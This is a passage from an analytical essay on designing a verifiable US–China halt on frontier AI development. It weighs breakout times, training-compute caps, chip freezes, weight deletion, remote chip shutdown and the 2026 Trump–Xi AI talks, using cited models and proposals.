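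The pause proposal modelled on the Iran deal calls for a longer breakout time, at least two to three years before anyone could reach dangerous AI. The extra time is an explicit allowance for error, because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. An estimate of three years might turn out to be one, which is about as long as slow institutions need to react. Starting with an estimate of one year would leave them too little time if the true figure were four months.

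This margin is the time needed to reach dangerous AI rather than the rival's frozen level, so one limit can serve both countries. But in September 2026 the author thought that fully self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the current pace, so a halt at today's frontier would fall short of the target. The author would therefore delete the weights of the strongest unpublished models. Deletion can push everyone back only to the level of the best published models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. That would bring the total to roughly 18 to 32 months, which might not be enough, so the author would also restrict chips.

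Deletion would mostly set back the United States, because the models to be deleted belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, while many of the best Chinese models are already public and nobody can recall them. A margin of two to three years would erase most of the US lead before the halt began, so Washington would probably find the longest proposed margin the hardest to accept.

Plan A doesn't state a margin in months. The planners accept that the two countries would end up nearly level under their shared ceiling. Warning time would come almost entirely from inspections and from how few chips a cheating country could hide, rather than from the capability gap.

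If China's models were level with America's, China would need about 15 months to gain a twelve-month lead, instead of 19, at the shares of world compute that Plan A projects for 2040 (35% for the United States and 20% for China). Washington would have given up its lead in models and part of its lead in chips. In return, it would be able to see nearly everything that China's chips are doing.

### Would both sides sign Plan A?

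Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington and Beijing would not accept the same deal. Plan A attracts Beijing by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman thinks better inspections can't fix this, because they show whether a government is keeping a promise but don't give it a reason to make one.

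The figures above support Friedman on the main point. Any gap that gives one side a year's warning gives the other a few months at most, however good the inspectors are. But the figures also suggest that the bargaining range isn't always empty. Whether it is depends on whether Washington would treat a small Chinese lead as a defeat, and Friedman doesn't distinguish a small lead from a decisive one.

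According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners reason that China shares American worries about AI moving too fast and also worries that it is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The post acknowledges that the American side of the bargain assumes the United States has unusually wise leaders. Friedman reports that the planners individually give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

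A critic who raised China's side of the question with the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at about eight months and wasn't sure whether it would grow. The critic argued that China already leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and that a confident, rising country might not think a gap of a few months in AI justified one of the most intrusive agreements in history. China might not see the danger even if the danger were real.

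One of the planners conceded much of this, saying that the argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The planner replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally has the stronger motive. This makes sense for each government separately, but it doesn't show that both would want a deal at the same time, as an agreement requires. The likeliest time may be when neither is confident of winning, which is also when the gap gives Washington the least warning.

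Friedman also suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that comes with foreign inspectors. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as a matter of its own survival, so Beijing might turn down a tie that looks generous to outsiders.

Maintaining a tie also requires someone to decide when the ceiling rises and which methods are too dangerous. In Plan A's scenario, one such dispute ends with the two presidents shouting at each other by telephone until Xi gives way. The same critic pointed out that governments usually sign agreements to avoid settling matters by threats. A voting rule would not help much, because any rule that one country liked would probably let it outvote the other. The planner replied that even loose arrangements, with open research and each country able to destroy the other's chips,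 would be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to suggest a better structure.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes no margin and questions whether the two sides would bargain so hard over relative position. It compares a halt to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, and argues that governments that feared superintelligence as much as those allies feared Hitler would accept some risk from each other. MIRI imagines that one country is fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

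The comparison shows how fear could shrink the margins each side demanded, but wartime allies still bargained over position. MIRI notes that they planned the postwar order while still fighting, as at Bretton Woods, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat. It also acknowledges that people could dispute whether the threat from AI is clear or external. Leaders who were only half convinced of the threat would probably still care how many months of margin they had.

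### What the two governments have said and done in 2026

The official record contains no margin, training limit or inspection system. Both governments have spoken about AI risks, which has so far led to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In May Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to apply American best practices and values and then spread them worldwide. No other American official has come closer to saying that the purpose of the lead in these talks is to let Washington set the terms.

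Some campaigners hoped the September summit would take up a pause. Stanciuc reported that the American side kept chip export controls out of the preparatory talks. Trump and Xi then agreed to Bessent's incident alert channel and a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council writes "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

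Trump said at that meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had also said that beating China was the main thing that mattered in the AI race, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither statement indicates how large a lead he wanted.

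On 10 November Bessent said that, through the dialogue, the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep people in command of the technology and alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either country to slow down. A week later neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

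At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Both remarks come from the official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The same day, Trump told the wider summit of Pacific economies that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

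BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement in Shenzhen, on minimum guardrails for AI safety. It gave no details, and the Chinese account mentions no such agreement. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. A halt could not work without one, because inspectors need to know what they are looking for before anyone can estimate how far away it is.

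Washington's position on the gap is clearer from its actions than from its statements. It tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the improved relationship. Having fewer chips would slow China's research and widen the gap, which is what we would expect the leader to want. Beijing has asked for coordination and human control, but has not publicly asked the United States to slow down or share its lead. Either government could privately have a figure in mind for the margin, but neither has published anything that depends on one.

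Instead of a grand bargain, Friedman recommends starting with notifications, a crisis hotline and shared tests for dangerous abilities, and the measures the two governments have agreed on resemble these first steps. Friedman would add limited inspections of civilian data centres and an easing of export controls in return for compliance. Easing export controls would make the capability gap itself a subject of negotiation, and Washington has so far kept it out of the talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

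## Which terms would lengthen breakout time?

Whatever the size of the capability gap, at least one government gets less than a year of warning. But breakout time also depends on the defector's chips, its research methods and what it can copy. An agreement can limit each of these, though some limits help only one side.

### Limits on training

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and allows those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under supervision. The developer of a supervised run must show inspectors its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and start only when an American and a Chinese inspector at the site both agree. According to MIRI's *Summary*, by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the limit.

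A country that leaves openly can ignore these limits, so they do little to lengthen its breakout time. They matter more for covert projects. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, a site that size would reach the legal limit in a day and a half, but would need four years for a run of 10^27 operations, about the size of the largest runs of early 2026. A project small enough to stay hidden would therefore need years to complete a run that large.

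Better algorithms weaken this protection. After two more years of progress at the recent rate, the hidden site could train an equally good model in about five months, so the limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the US and China both approved it.

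### Fewer chips or less copying

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the rate at which copying closes the gap lengthens the baseline follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of its research capacity, for instance by restricting its supply of chips, lengthens it to only 13.3. These results suggest that Washington should worry more about secrecy than about chips.

That ranking depends on the follower and the date, since the baseline follower mostly copies and these figures are for a defection on the first day. The table gives times in months from rerunning Gan's equations for the follower closest to China's position, which gets 41% from copying.

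| Term | First day | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Copying halved | 8.3 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 8.3 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| No growth in chips | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

On the first day of the agreement, halving either the growth in chips or the amount of copying adds about three weeks to breakout time. After two years, slower growth in chips adds more than two months, but less copying adds only a few days because the follower is by then doing most of the work itself.

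A freeze on the number of chips has the largest effect, and it also helps Beijing. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a twelve-month lead is decisive. If chips keep multiplying, Beijing's warning time falls from six months to 1.7 months after two years. With a freeze, it would be about seven months. A freeze would also slow a legal American restart, which Beijing has reason to fear. With the same chips as on the first day, the United States would take 18 months after restarting to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, instead of three and a half months.

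Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could come close to a freeze by jointly capping yearly chip production at enough to replace worn-out chips and allow modest growth. The stated purpose is to prevent a rapid breakout. The cap would rule out extra computing that customers would have used, and that Plan A's planners want for safer but less efficient methods. A freeze would also preserve an American advantage of about five to one in AI supercomputing power. Without a cap, that advantage would probably grow, since Huawei produces far less compute than Nvidia, so the United States would be giving up more than China.

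Stopping all chip production would shrink the stock as chips wore out. The same follower would need about 12 months to catch up if it had half its chips left, and about 15 months if it had a quarter. The gains are modest because copying continues however many chips remain. Destroying every AI chip and chip factory could lengthen breakout time far more, but Scher and colleagues decline to propose it because they think inspectors can track chips well enough. Their draft halts production only at factories that inspectors cannot monitor.

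The proposed agreement is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, since chips last a few years but a factory keeps producing them. A country could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave. Members would therefore need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to sell the machines to each other. In practice, this would give Washington a treaty right to veto Chinese purchases that it already tries to block with export controls.

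### Research and secrecy

A freeze on chips would hold breakout time steady only if algorithms also stopped improving. On the rough test used earlier, algorithmic progress would shorten equal rivals' twelve-month breakout time by about seven months over two years. A fully effective research ban would prevent that loss, and a ban that halved the rate of progress would prevent about two and a half months of it.

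The draft would ban or require supervision of research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, splitting a training run among many small sites, and improving AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. Officials would interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might do banned work.

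Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. One study they cite estimates that the transformer cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A ban would make such a jump less likely, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could still achieve one in secret, and Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors would struggle to detect small groups.

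Secrecy about existing methods and models is a different kind of term because it lengthens only Washington's warning. American companies could adopt it without a treaty, and it would help the United States pause alone. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses for as long as its lead allows faces a 29% chance of catastrophe. Halving copying lets the leader pause for longer and lowers the chance to 18%, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lowers it only to 24%.

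Plan A proposes the opposite, publishing nearly all training methods. The parties to a treaty would have to choose between openness, which makes research easier to check, and secrecy, which keeps a cheater further behind.

### Deleting the strongest models

The pause proposal modelled on the Iran deal treats chips and permitted models as substitutes. Its author suggests that a halt allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one allowing only Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. That pairing is a guess. As a rough guide, under Gan's square-root rule, doubling the chips makes research about 41% faster, so a country that was a year away from dangerous AI would need only eight and a half months. To restore the year, the agreement would have to set the country back by about five months of progress at the old pace.

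The author also wants the permitted level to be adjustable. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authorities might delete the strongest permitted model and fall back to the one before it. They can't delete weights that have already been published, so they would also have to stop companies from publishing stronger models.

Deletion lengthens some breakout times and shortens others. Everyone would be further from dangerous AI, but China could pass the American frontier more easily because that frontier would be lower. If deletion cut the gap from six months to three, then under Gan's full equations China would pass the American level in about 4.9 months instead of 7.6, and the United States would need nine months instead of six to build a twelve-month lead. China would gain on both measures, and the United States would gain only if it cared more about dangerous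 AI in general than about Chinese AI in particular.

Deletion would also be hard to verify. The weights of a very large model fit on a single hard drive, so inspectors could watch a company delete one copy without learning whether it had kept another. A side that secretly kept a copy could return to the old frontier in hours, while a side that deleted every copy would have to train the model again. Storing the weights under the seals of both governments would avoid this imbalance, because both could recover them. But a government that openly left the agreement could break the seals at once, so storage would add almost nothing to its breakout time.

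### Destroying the new chips if the deal fails

An agreement that lets the number of chips grow could still require both countries to give up the new ones if it collapses. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants both sides to then return roughly to where they stood before the deal.

One method, described by 80,000 Hours, is to let each country switch off its rival's chips. In Forethought's account of Plan A, each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other. Scher and colleagues think that on-chip controls able to withstand a determined government are two to five years away, though engineers might be able to adapt existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

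The other method, from Plan A, is to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* explains that each site should be near the rival because, if it were farther away, its owner would be more likely to fight for it or succeed in holding it, or neither side might bother to destroy it. Each country's stored reserve could include chips with a safer model built permanently into the hardware.

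The extra time depends on how soon the rival acts. Suppose two equal countries have complied for two years, their chips have multiplied sixteenfold, and one defects. By Gan's formula, it needs 3.9 months to build a lead worth twelve months of full-speed progress at the start of the halt. If both countries lose all their new chips a month after the defection, the defector needs about 11 months in total, assuming it saves its weights and its remaining chips multiply at the usual rate. If they lose them after three months, it needs about seven, and after four months it has already built the lead.

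MIRI's draft leaves out these devices, though Scher and colleagues list them as options for governments that fear withdrawal. Instead, a country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. A country that complied would have almost no means of breaking out by the time it left. A government leaving in order to race would keep its chips, as North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause would then mainly give the other members a legal basis for sanctions or an attack.

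### False alarms and striking first

Destruction would make false alarms much more damaging. In an ordinary halt, a false alarm could restart a race, but under Plan A it could also lead to the destruction of both countries' new data centres, and probably most of their factories and robots. The false-alarm rate that gave an honest country an 11% chance of being falsely accused within 36 months gives it a 32% chance over ten years.

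A government facing that loss would wait for better evidence, and the plan does not leave time for that. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might destroy data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would prevent the delay, but no person would have a last chance to notice a mistake. That seems too great a risk, since the agreement exists largely because people do not yet trust AI systems with decisions of this kind.

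Withholding the "continue" messages would stop the chips without destroying them, and sending the messages again would restart them. A government could therefore act within hours on evidence that would not justify blowing up the chips, and a false alarm would interrupt service for a few days. But a cheater could disable the switch in advance, so the agreement would still need some way to destroy the chips if they kept running.

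Destroying data centres also gives an advantage to whichever country acts first. A country planning to defect would prepare troops to hold its own data centres and plan to attack its rival's as soon as the defection was discovered. A rival that expected this might strike on weak evidence. Forethought proposes banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. This would make the data centres harder to defend but wouldn't stop a missile attack on the other side's.

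The arrangement also works less well with more than two countries. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. Washington could not then shut down Europe's AI by itself. It would have to trust Beijing to shut down the rest, and Beijing and Europe might cheat together instead.

### Living with a shorter breakout time

Some terms make cheating less attractive without changing breakout time. Gan's example is a commitment by the follower to match the leader's pace of safety research, which inspectors would verify. In Gan's baseline, the follower learns how to make AI safe half as fast as the leader. The commitment cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month halt from 2.3% to 1.6%.

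Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk under a working halt. The value of complying rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the breakout time that both sides need falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. They would keep the halt until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. For the follower closest to China's position, the halt would last until about month 8 instead of month 2.5.

The size of this gain is uncertain. The term cuts the risk by 0.7 percentage points in the model but by 3.2 points in the game, because the game starts from a higher risk. Each point cut would extend the halt by about two months, so 0.7 points would add only about a month and a half. But the term should add little to the cost of monitoring, since inspectors would already be in the data centres, and in Gan's example it is still worthwhile if it raises that cost by up to 27%.

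A fixed end date makes late defections pointless, because the leader restarts before the follower can catch up. In a twelve-month halt with the follower closest to China's position, this protection begins around month 6. Without matched safety research, neither side would willingly keep the halt between month 2.5 and month 6. With it, on Gan's more generous figures, both would keep the halt for the whole year if each could respond immediately to a defection. If responses took a month, there would again be a period of nearly two months when they would not both willingly keep it. MIRI's draft has no end date, only a review every three years, so it lacks this protection and relies more heavily on limiting chips and research.

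The agreement could also tighten inspection standards on a published schedule. To keep deterring the baseline follower, inspectors would have to cut the average time they take to find a secret programme from 31 months on the first day to about 22 after a year and 18.5 after eighteen months. Costs would rise at the same rate, so in Gan's game the schedule becomes too expensive in month 18.9. With a freeze on chips, the 31-month standard would be enough throughout.

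A faster restart helps too, and each month saved adds about four months to the baseline halt. But a term that made restarting easier for everyone would also help a defector. MIRI's option of slow cables between chips, which are fast enough to run models but not to train them, has the opposite problem. A defector would have to rewire its data centres before training, but its rival would have to do the same before responding, so the two delays would cancel out. Governments can get around both problems by agreeing in advance what evidence justifies a restart and who orders it.

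### What each side could trade

The table shows how some of the terms would shift the balance if chips were frozen and a ban kept algorithms from improving. It uses the follower closest to China's position and a six-month gap, except in the last row. Under those conditions, the times don't depend on how long the halt lasts.

| Added to the freeze | China passes the frozen American level | United States builds a twelve-month lead |
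|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |
| Half as much copying by China | 10.4 months | 7.2 months |
| Twice as many chips for China | 7.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Weights deleted, so that the gap is three months | 5.6 months | 11.8 months |

Secrecy terms favour Washington, while deletion terms favour Beijing. Extra chips for China would shorten Washington's warning by 2.3 months without lengthening Beijing's. But Chinese companies could use them to serve customers, and Friedman already suggests offering easier export controls in return for compliance. If Beijing accepted tighter American secrecy in exchange for the chips, China would need 7.7 months to break out and the United States 7.2, so the two governments would have nearly equal warning. Washington could not take the chips back if the deal failed, so it would probably insist on selling only chips that stop working without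 an American licence.
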